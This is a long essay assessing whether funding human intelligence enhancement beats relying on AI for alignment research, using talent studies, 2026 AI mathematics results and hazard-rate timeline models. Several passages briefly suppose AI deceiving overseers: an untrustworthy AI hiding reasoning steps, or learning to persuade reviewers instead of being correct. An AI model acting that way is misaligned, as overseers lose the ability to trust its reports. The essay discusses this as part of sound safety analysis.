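Drive and interest also matter a good deal. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) followed up SMPY's 714 graduate students, who were at top American science and engineering departments in 1992. After 25 years, 152 of them had become leaders in their fields, for example as tenured professors at major research universities or holders of at least 20 patents. Scores on the graduate admissions test did not distinguish the leaders from the rest, but that means little because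 the test was too easy for this group, and about 30 percent of the men had the maximum score in maths. The leaders did differ in how much they worked. In their mid-30s, the male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week, compared with 49.4 for the other men, and the gap among women was nearly as large.

At about the same age, 26.6 percent of these graduate students held patents, compared with 19 percent of the people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on the maths SAT as children. The graduate students had already chosen science, while many of the gifted children went into medicine, law or business. Enhanced people would also be free to choose other careers, so only some of them would work on alignment.

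Founding a field is rarer than any of these achievements, and the people who do it may differ from other successful scientists. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on more than 34,000 top performers in science, music, sport and chess. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates had less citation impact early on than 1,595 nominees who never won. Compared with 307 winners of Germany's highest science award, 45 German Nobel laureates in the sciences took longer to become full professors and had worked in a wider range of disciplines.

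Güllich and colleagues report in their review that the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of later earners are 99 percent different people. This is weaker evidence against the importance of ability than it seems. They measure the overlap as a share of everyone in either group, and the second group is five times the size of the first, so the groups would still be 80 percent different even if every gifted child became a high earner. High earners are also a poor stand-in for founders of new sciences.

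The finding about breadth is more useful. It suggests that a slow start and time spent in other fields help produce a new science. A funder could pay for that now, with long fellowships for people alive today. The review measured early performance and careers, so it doesn't show that the laureates were any less intelligent than their rivals.

The proposal's target IQ of 205 is also about 45 points above the minimum for the most able SMPY group, and no study can show whether the benefits of ability continue, level off or accelerate in that range.

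### The alchemists' problem

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists to make a specific claim about overconfidence, rather than the general claim that smarter people produce more. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that real knowledge should feel different from a sense of enlightenment, and that people confuse the two because they are not careful or self-aware enough. Scientists cling to pet theories until experiments force them to stop, and some never stop. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers, though still making plenty of mistakes, would no longer be systematically overconfident.

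Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* concludes that extra brainpower helps safety more than it adds to the danger. People trying to build powerful AI can learn from failures and try again, but those trying to make it safe may get only one attempt at the stage that matters, so they have to rely more on theory and foresight. He also concludes that humanity is "still bottlenecked on ideas".

On this account, alignment research mainly lacks feedback, and intelligence matters because it can substitute for it. This makes the argument more precise but invites the objection that chemistry emerged from alchemy without anyone getting smarter. Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle were exceptionally able, yet both spent years on alchemy. Chemists later began to publish their methods, weigh what went in and what came out, and repeat each other's experiments, and these institutions caught errors that brilliant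 individuals had kept making. Alignment researchers can do some of the same things now. They can try their methods on systems too weak to do lasting harm, plant known flaws in a model to see whether colleagues find them, and pay rival teams to break a proposal before anyone relies on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that none of this is enough if the first serious error with superintelligence is fatal. The disagreement therefore depends on how well results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If they carry over fairly well, more experiments and better institutions will help, and existing people can run them. If they hardly carry over, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that somebody has to work out the answer by thinking. The truth may lie anywhere between these cases, and a funder who is unsure should expect the experiments to be worth something.

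Einstein is a mixed example of a person who got there by thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares present him, because he also spent roughly the last three decades of his life on a unified field theory that came to nothing. The ability that led him to general relativity in 1915 did not enable him to see in 1940 that he was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is why they want people abler than Einstein, and perhaps such people would see their own mistakes. The SMPY results can't support that claim, because they count publications, patents and tenure, which referees, examiners and committees had to approve. They are evidence that ability raises output where other people catch mistakes, but they don't measure whether abler people can do without those checks.

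If an enhanced team found a real solution, the AI companies would still have to adopt it, and governments might have to make them. If ordinary experts can check the solution, then they are already better at telling good proposals from bad ones than the alchemist comparison implies. If they can't, everyone else will have to take the team's word for it, and a company under commercial pressure could easily choose to believe an expert whose advice suits it better.

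The premise is most convincing when applied to the field's lack of a paradigm. New research directions seem to come from few people, and someone much more capable than any living researcher might find one that nobody else would. But the evidence for other shortages is more direct, and money can start to reduce those shortages this year.

### Is governance short of ability too?

AI governance needs a separate answer because its problems are only partly intellectual, and a higher IQ is not an obvious remedy for the gaps Teichman found there. The main one was knowledge of policy combined with experience inside government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people pick it up through mentors and internships. Employers also wanted people who can explain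 technical matters to non-experts, build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on technical work, because Teichman did fewer interviews on governance.

Benson-Tilsen partly disagrees. *HIA and X-risk part 1* lists persuading nearly everyone to refrain from building AGI for a hundred years among the things nobody knows how to do. He also thinks that wisdom, good values and better public debate are hard cognitive tasks that more brainpower would help with. He has a point about the long run, because nobody knows how to keep a ban in place for a century while the knowledge needed to break it spreads, and cleverer institutional design might help.

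For the next few years, political will looks scarcer than intelligence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a fair comparison. Diplomats finished the text in 1996, after scientists had spent decades working out how to detect tests, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. More intelligent drafting would not have won over enough senators. A government that wanted to halt frontier AI development would face real technical questions about verification, but it would first have to decide to halt it, and that decision depends on voters, rival states, companies' lobbying and officials' trust in the people warning them.

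Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares all want AI development to pause or stop first, so their plans face a political obstacle before any enhanced child is old enough to help.

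## Can AI supply the extra research ability instead?

Advocates of enhancement assume that only cleverer people can supply the ideas alignment research lacks. If AI can supply them before enhanced children grow up, enhancement loses most of its value to a funder worried about AI. A child born in 2027 would start research around 2050, which leaves more than twenty years for AI to develop this ability.

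AI research effort could also grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that once AI does as much research as all human researchers, its contribution would grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a given AI was falling tenfold a year and the computing power for running it was growing 2.5-fold. If that growth lasted two years, AI would be doing about 600 times as much research as people, and a child born when the two were equal would be only two years old.

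Forethought expects the biggest gains from AI in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Much of alignment theory also advances by reasoning, while enhancement depends on slow experiments. AI might speed up the laboratory work, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, but enhanced children would still take years to grow up.

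### What AI had done by late 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, thought his field might have advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it tried, so it tried more than 3,700.

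Later that month OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting each of n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n × log log n ÷ √(log n). The factor multiplying n approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive c.

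Anthropic had found a similar algorithm independently. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments), or around 10 million words. Even at $100 per million tokens, this output would cost $1,400, excluding any failed attempts and the cost of training the model.

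A person contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

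In August, a proof of the hypothesis still seemed out of reach. Claude had just raised a bound on a related question from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but Anthropic said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Both statements may have been right, since the November proof need not have used the August techniques, but anyone who inferred from them that a proof was far off was wrong within three months.

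### How much AI research AI already does

Mathematics is only indirect evidence about alignment. AI companies' own research is more direct evidence, because a lot of alignment work also consists of training models and running experiments on them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

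IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

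An obvious weakness of the estimate is that an AI graded its own contribution. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, a lenient grader would have inflated both figures, so the increase since February is better evidence than either figure alone. The estimate also covers all AI research and development, and Claude's share of alignment research could be higher or lower.

AI leads a quarter of the work but has not made the whole much faster. In its risk report for August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A likely reason is that Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become the constraint, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. By Amdahl's law,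 if people must do a fraction h of a project themselves, AI can speed the project up by at most a factor of 1/h, however fast the AI is. If h is a quarter, the limit is fourfold. For alignment research, h depends largely on how long people need to judge the AI's output.

### Does AI only rearrange what people have already thought?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that present AI systems can supply the missing ideas. He thinks they mostly reuse thinking that people have already done and written down. In psychologists' terms, they have a lot of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skill) but lack the fluid intelligence needed to deal with something really new. He points out that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn something and is much worse at coming up with good new concepts. He published this view before most of the results above.

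The model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a strict version of his view. Researchers had built many results on the hypothesis since 1999. Nobody had written down an algorithm that refuted it, so the model could not have copied one, and nobody guided the model to one.

A looser version of the argument is still plausible. The 92 entries in the bibliography of Anthropic's paper range from satisfiability to tensors and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the model combined tools people had already made. But human mathematicians also combine existing tools, and a new combination that settles a famous question is most of what a funder would want from an enhanced researcher. A better test of fluid intelligence is whether AI produces concepts that people go on to use. There are early signs that it does. Two researchers posted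 simpler versions of the 3-SAT argument within days, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the new ideas in the Riemann proof.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years. He still thinks AI won't settle P versus NP on its own, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models on it to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon, because nobody has a good approach. A commenter objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would have to be just as sure that people couldn't solve the problem in hundreds of years.

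P versus NP is the better analogy for advocates of enhancement, because they think alignment, like P versus NP, lacks an approach. But Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", so his pessimism is no reason to expect more from people than from AI.

Benson-Tilsen may also be right that AI is slow to learn deep new skills. A language model acquires most of them during training, so a new skill may have to wait for the next model, which could make AI a slower learner than a gifted person. But companies now release new models every few months, so this wait is much shorter than the wait for enhanced children. His view was a reasonable guess about systems that had produced little original work, but the results of October and November should considerably lower a funder's confidence in it.

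### Why a proof checker doesn't settle whether AI is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger reply, which works even if AI is as original as any mathematician. They argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers have no ground truth with which to train an AI to be good at alignment, in addition to the problem that nobody could check its answers.

Mathematicians have both a way to check answers and a source of ground truth. To certify the Riemann proof, volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the right statement and ran several independent checkers on it. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Nobody had to trust Claude or even follow the argument. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own machine checks found no errors. He is also writing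 a guide to the proof with AI's help, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why.

A checker also lets people pick out the successes, so OpenAI's AI could fail on nine problems in ten and still change a field. Suppose instead that an AI writes 100 alignment proposals, 10 of them sound, and that expert reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones. They would accept 9 sound proposals and 18 unsound ones, so two-thirds of what they accept would be wrong. Asking for 1,000 proposals wouldn't change that proportion. Training the AI to win the reviewers' approval could raise it, because the AI might learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

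Researchers could try to turn safety into mathematics, but someone would have to define "safe" formally. Number theorists have vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and agree on what it says, but nobody has written a comparable statement of the claim that a superhuman system will not harm people.

A correct theorem can also be irrelevant in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm does no better than trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. A proof about an idealised AI could likewise be correct without showing anything about the system a company is about to release.

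Without a way to check an AI's alignment proposal, people have to trust the AI that wrote it, and alignment research was supposed to find out whether they can. Reading the AI's reasoning helps only if it shows how the AI reached its answer, and an untrustworthy AI could leave out the steps that would show it is untrustworthy. Better AI may therefore produce more alignment research without giving people more reason to trust the results.

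### How much of alignment research people can check

Research tasks differ a great deal in how well people can check them, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far if they mean that people can check nothing in alignment.

| Task | What can check the answer | How far people could rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about a training method | A proof checker, once people agree on the statement | Almost completely |
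| Finding a flaw that colleagues planted in a model | The colleagues, who know the answer | Largely |
| Making a model score better on a safety test | The test, though a model can pass without being safe | Partly |
| Predicting whether a method will still work on much stronger systems | Experience with those systems, perhaps too late | Little |
| Deciding that a superhuman system is safe to release | Nothing conclusive in advance | Only as far as they already trust the AI |

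Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research builds on these differences. He would start with experimental work, which people can judge by ordinary scientific standards, and use the results to make AI more trustworthy on conceptual questions. Each step needs an AI only somewhat more capable than the ones people have already tested. The plan fails if the last steps are unlike all the earlier ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be.

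The events of 2026 also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI able to solve alignment would be clever enough to be dangerous. The best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and Claude helped to prove it without any disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that solving alignment requires understanding minds and anticipating deception, and that an AI with those skills would be more dangerous than one good at number theory. That is plausible, but they can no longer base their argument on the difficulty of alignment alone.

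### What people would still have to do

If AI produces most of the ideas, human ability becomes scarce in other tasks, such as choosing problems. OpenAI's AI worked on questions that people had already posed, and the Riemann hypothesis carried a $1 million prize. Alignment researchers have no agreed list of precise questions whose answers would make AI safe, and employers already find that judging which questions are good is the hardest skill to cultivate.

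Judgement is also scarce, even where checkers exist. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. When Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, written using Claude, the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it was poorly written. IT之家 reports that automatic systems at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work for further checks each week, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

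People must also decide whom to trust when they can't follow an argument themselves. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, partly so that they can monitor figures such as the 26 percent. These evaluators are valuable mainly because they are independent and can see the data, and a higher IQ would not give them independence or access. Enhanced researchers would also need other people's trust. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would deserve it more than an AI would, because they would keep human values. That is an advantage, but a well-meaning person can still be wrong about a proposal that nobody can check.

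AI could even make enhanced people more valuable as judges. In the example of the 100 proposals, a reviewer who accepted only 2 percent of the unsound ones would let through about 2 of them along with the 9 sound ones, so more than four-fifths of the accepted proposals would be sound. Extra AI output could not raise the share that high in a field with ordinary reviewers. But the field will need such judges when AI starts to write serious alignment proposals. That could happen within a few years, and no enhanced child will be ready by then.

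Enhanced people would have time to grow up and judge proposals only if AI development halted for decades. Unless the halt also took existing systems out of use, ordinary researchers would spend those decades working with AI that can already refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A funder paying for enhancement would be betting that ordinary researchers still couldn't tell a sound proposal from an unsound one by then, and that enhanced people could.

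## Would enhanced people arrive in time?

Enhanced people can help with alignment only if they are old enough to do research before AGI arrives. With reprogenetics, scientists first have to develop the method. The children then have to be conceived and born, spend 15 to 25 years growing up and training, and have enough time left to solve the alignment problem. Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, since even children born today would still be at school.

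A fast timeline starts from the Metaculus forecast of a first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells in 2033. If that child were already strongly enhanced, started research at 15 and needed five years to solve the problem, the solution would come in 2053, 27 years from now. A slower timeline allows 20 years to develop the method, one for the pregnancy, 20 for growing up and ten for the research, or 51 years in all. Benson-Tilsen's standard example, in which extra effort brings the solution forward from year 50 to year 40, fits the slower timeline.

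Money can mostly speed up development of the method, since it can't make children grow up faster. Shortening the slower timeline by ten years would mean developing the method in half the time. Both timelines also count the years of growing up from the first birth, but a research field needs more than one person. Benson-Tilsen wants large-scale enhancement because he expects wisdom, creativity and persistence to be harder to raise than intelligence, so people with all of these traits would have to occur by chance in a large enough group. Clinics would need years after the first birth to produce that group.

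### What ten years are worth

The argument for paying for something so slow rests on a simple model. Let h be the hazard rate, applied here to the arrival of AGI instead of to a catastrophe, and suppose it is the same every year. The world gets through one year without AGI with probability 1 − h, through two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If AGI means catastrophe unless a rescue comes first, (1 − h)^T is also the chance that a rescue in year T comes soon enough. Bringing the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40 therefore raises the chance of survival by

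(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

which is the chance that AGI would have arrived during those ten years.

| Hazard rate | AGI as likely as not within | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Gain from the ten-year speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 36% | 8 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

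The gain peaks at 8.2 percentage points, when the hazard rate is about 2.2 percent. At higher rates, AGI usually comes first even if enhanced people are ready in year 40, and at lower rates, AGI is less likely to arrive during the ten years.

Benson-Tilsen says several funders have told him that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to matter. He replies that their level of confidence matters a lot. The speed-up adds 0.7 points if a funder gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and 8.1 points if the funder gives it a 40 percent chance. He regards a hazard rate of 10 percent as extremely aggressive, and even that leaves a gain of about 1 point, which is a lot if the alternative is extinction. The arithmetic is right, so any disagreement has to be about the inputs.

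### What the model assumes

The model assumes that AGI will certainly cause a catastrophe if it arrives before the enhanced people are ready, that they will certainly prevent one if they are ready first, and that the hazard rate will stay fixed for 50 years. The first two assumptions overstate the gain. If AGI without enhancement had a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and enhanced people had a 20 percent chance of preventing it, the 5-point gain in the table would shrink to half a point.

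The risk from AGI may also fall while the children grow up. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a guess of a 50 percent risk of catastrophe if superintelligence were built immediately, falling by about one percentage point with each further year of alignment research. If that decline started now, the risk would be 9 percent for AGI in year 41 and zero for AGI in year 50. At a hazard rate of 5 percent, the ten-year speed-up would then be worth about a quarter of a percentage point instead of 5 points.

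These guesses are very rough, and Benson-Tilsen would reject them, since he thinks ordinary alignment research achieves almost nothing. But his case holds only if that stays true for decades, even with the AI help ordinary researchers will have by then.

The fixed hazard rate is hard to defend, because there are arguments both that the rate will fall and that it will rise. Shulman has argued that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now, because companies are increasing computing power about four times as fast as over most of AI's history. They are running quickly through the amounts that AGI might need, so the hazard should fall later if they can't keep up the pace. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), answered that this argument holds only if companies are scaling up everything AGI requires. He thinks it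 also requires deep new ideas about intelligence, which come one after another and mostly from a few people. On his view, the hazard rate starts low and rises.

### Fast worlds and slow worlds

A funder who can't tell which of them is right is unsure about h itself. Suppose she gives 80 percent weight to a fast world where h is 20 percent and 20 percent weight to a slow world where h is 3 percent. She then puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 88 percent, so most people would say she has short timelines. The ten-year speed-up is worth 0.012 points in the fast world and 7.76 in the slow one, and the weighted sum is

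0.8 × 0.012 + 0.2 × 7.76 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

More than 99 percent of that gain comes from the slow world. If she had averaged the two hazard rates first, she would have got 16.6 percent a year and a gain of only 0.06 points. Planning around that single best guess would make her undervalue enhancement by a factor of more than 25.

Some real forecasts of AI progress imply a hazard that falls over time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. He put the chance at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. If it hasn't happened already, that works out at a chance of about 24 percent each year until 2030 and 13 percent each year afterwards. Several years without an automated coder would be evidence that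 building one is harder than people thought.

The same thing happens to the funder considering two worlds. If ten years pass without AGI, the weight she should give the slow world rises from 20 to 63 percent, and she may wish she had funded enhancement earlier. Benson-Tilsen argues this from experience, because he regrets spending the past decade on alignment instead. In his 2023 essay, he adds that even a correct consensus can produce a bad set of grants. If every funder supports only the few projects that look best on the most common forecast, a project that helps in 30 years but not in ten gets no funding.

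He is right about that, but there are other uses for money in the slow world. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a long scenario in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2045. By then the AI safety community would have had 20 more years to build its understanding and funds, and might lack good ways to spend the money. A funder could therefore save her money for the slow world and decide later. Enhancement is a partial exception because spending more later can't make children grow up faster. Yet a child conceived now would be only 18 at the end of 2045, so even Forethought's long scenario is too short for almost anyone whose enhancement depends on a method still to be developed.

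### A year sooner or a year's pause

In the model, speeding up enhancement by a year is worth exactly as much as pausing AI development for a year, provided the pause brings the hazard down to zero. The world has to get through T dangerous years before the rescue, and either measure reduces that to T − 1. With a rescue due in year 50, either one raises the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points at a hazard rate of 5 percent, and by 0.06 points at 10 percent.

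This doesn't depend on a constant hazard rate. The outcome depends only on whether AGI or the rescue comes first, and bringing the rescue forward by a year changes the gap between them as much as delaying AGI by a year. But the pause has to delay AGI by a full year. If researchers keep working out ideas during the pause and catch up afterwards, the delay will be shorter.

TsviBT calls a speed-up "almost as valuable" as a pause. A pause is worth more because it gives an extra year to alignment researchers and diplomats as well as to children, while a speed-up helps only if enhancement works. On the guess that a year of alignment research removes a percentage point of risk, a pause has some value even if no enhanced child is ever born.

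The two also help each other, because anything that lowers h makes enhancement more valuable. If governments halted AI development for 15 years and the hazard rate was 10 percent after that, bringing the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40 would be worth 4.7 points instead of 1.

### Which row do current forecasts support?

A forecast that AGI has probability p of arriving within n years implies a constant annual hazard rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). The rates implied by different forecasts span the table's full range and extend beyond it.

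The slower forecasts come mostly from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a panel of AI experts from April and May. They forecast when AI on general sale would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, each of which implies a hazard rate of about 2 percent a year. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction,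 gave a median of 2047.

In an earlier survey, from 2023, AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that answers to such surveys change substantially with the wording of the question. Benson-Tilsen's median in 2023 was around 2075, for something stronger than the panel's AGI: an AI that can work out for itself how to reshape the world and might kill everyone by doing so. He gave it a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, though he didn't trust the numbers much.

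People closer to the technology expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects it in two to three years, down from three to five, according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They base this on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

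| Forecast | What it is a forecast of | Implied hazard rate | Nearest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsviBT, 2023 | AGI that could take over the world | About 1.3% | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | About 2% | 2% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Human-level machine intelligence | About 3% | 2% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, reading two to three years as even odds | 21–29% | 20% |
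| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | Over 40% | Beyond 20% |

The 2 percent row is almost the best possible one for enhancement, so the panel's reliability matters. Its recent record is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most and that experts were also too slow. Todd, who is on the panel himself, expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people expected less, but AI had solved 94 percent by September. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at only 30 percent. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in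 September 2026, and it helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The panel gave its AGI dates months before either result.

AI company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. Things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives two to nine years, and a 50 percent chance within nine years still implies a hazard rate of 7 percent a year. There are reasons not to adopt the fastest forecasts. AI has done better than expected at mathematics but hasn't replaced most workers, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. A superhuman AI researcher is also not quite AGI, although Lifland and colleagues expect it to speed up everything that follows.

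Forecasts this confident also change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces how Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 by April 2025, to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Ten months later, he again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The milestones differ slightly, but anyone who had based a 20-year budget on either end of that range would have had to redo it within a year.

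Benson-Tilsen has a principled reason to stay near the slow rows, since he doubts that present AI can produce really new ideas. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate he took part in, contrasts language models with children, who largely work out for themselves what a chair is before learning the word. The autumn's results weaken his case but don't refute it, and he can reasonably give some probability to a necessary idea still being missing.

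On the evidence of late 2026, a funder should put most of her weight between the 10 and 20 percent rows and a minority on something slower. The mixture of fast and slow worlds represents this fairly, though it may be generous to enhancement. Its gain of 1.6 points depends almost entirely on the 20 percent weight she gives the slow world. If she lowers that weight to 5 percent, the gain falls to 0.4 points, before accounting for the chance that enhancement fails.

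### Would enhancing adults be quicker?

Enhancing adults avoids the wait for children to grow up. A 35-year-old alignment researcher already knows the field and could be back at work within months of treatment. Suppose a method for adults and one for embryos both took 20 years to develop. The first enhanced adults would be at work in year 20, and the first people enhanced as embryos in year 41. At a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that AGI has not arrived by then is 12 percent for the adults and 1.3 percent for those enhanced as embryos. The adult method could take about 21 years longer to develop and still put enhanced people to work as soon as the embryo method.

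Benson-Tilsen calls this reasoning "valid and compelling" and says he would work on adults if he thought they could be strongly enhanced within a couple of decades. He doubts it for several reasons, and the first is a lack of data. Geneticists can compare the genes and abilities of people already alive, and he thinks this has taught them enough to make a future child likely to have a world-class intellect. Nobody has a comparable dataset of changes to adult brains. A researcher who tried a treatment on one volunteer would wait a year for one data point, and the volunteer might score better on the second test just from having taken the first.

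Trials would also be slow. Each new treatment might take months or years to develop, and a volunteer might need years to learn new ways of thinking before any large gain showed. Animal tests are of little use except for checking safety, because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people. Stem-cell methods for reprogenetics, by contrast, can be tested many times in animals and in the laboratory.

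The adult brain is also less plastic. It has pruned many of its long-range connections, it forms few new structures, and its existing structures are more rigid. A child's development can compensate for a genetic change and keep everything working together, but in an adult that development has largely finished. The skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier also make treatments harder to deliver. Few patients would pay for the technology while it is being developed, whereas millions of babies have already been born through IVF and many parents would want healthier children. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the routes in a table but labels its figures "made-up numbers", so the ranking is Benson-Tilsen's judgement rather than a measurement.

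A defender of adult enhancement could answer that much of this slowness comes from a lack of money. A large programme could test many treatments on many volunteers at once, and Benson-Tilsen himself says he would probably join one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Brain interfaces need roughly a hundred times as many connections as present implants have. If each tenfold increase takes five years, they would get there in ten, well inside the 21-year allowance. Adult trials would at least show whether the treatment worked. Genetic scores come from people in the ordinary range, and nobody knows whether the effects keep adding up far outside it. If they don't, parents and funders would find out only when the children were in their teens.

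The last point is a good one, and Benson-Tilsen is too confident when he says reprogenetics probably needs no test from start to finish. But running trials in parallel doesn't help much unless there are promising treatments to test. Scientists know which genetic variants to aim for in embryos, but they mostly don't know what to change in an adult brain, even if they had a million working connections to it. Finding out could easily take more than two decades, or much less if somebody had the right idea.

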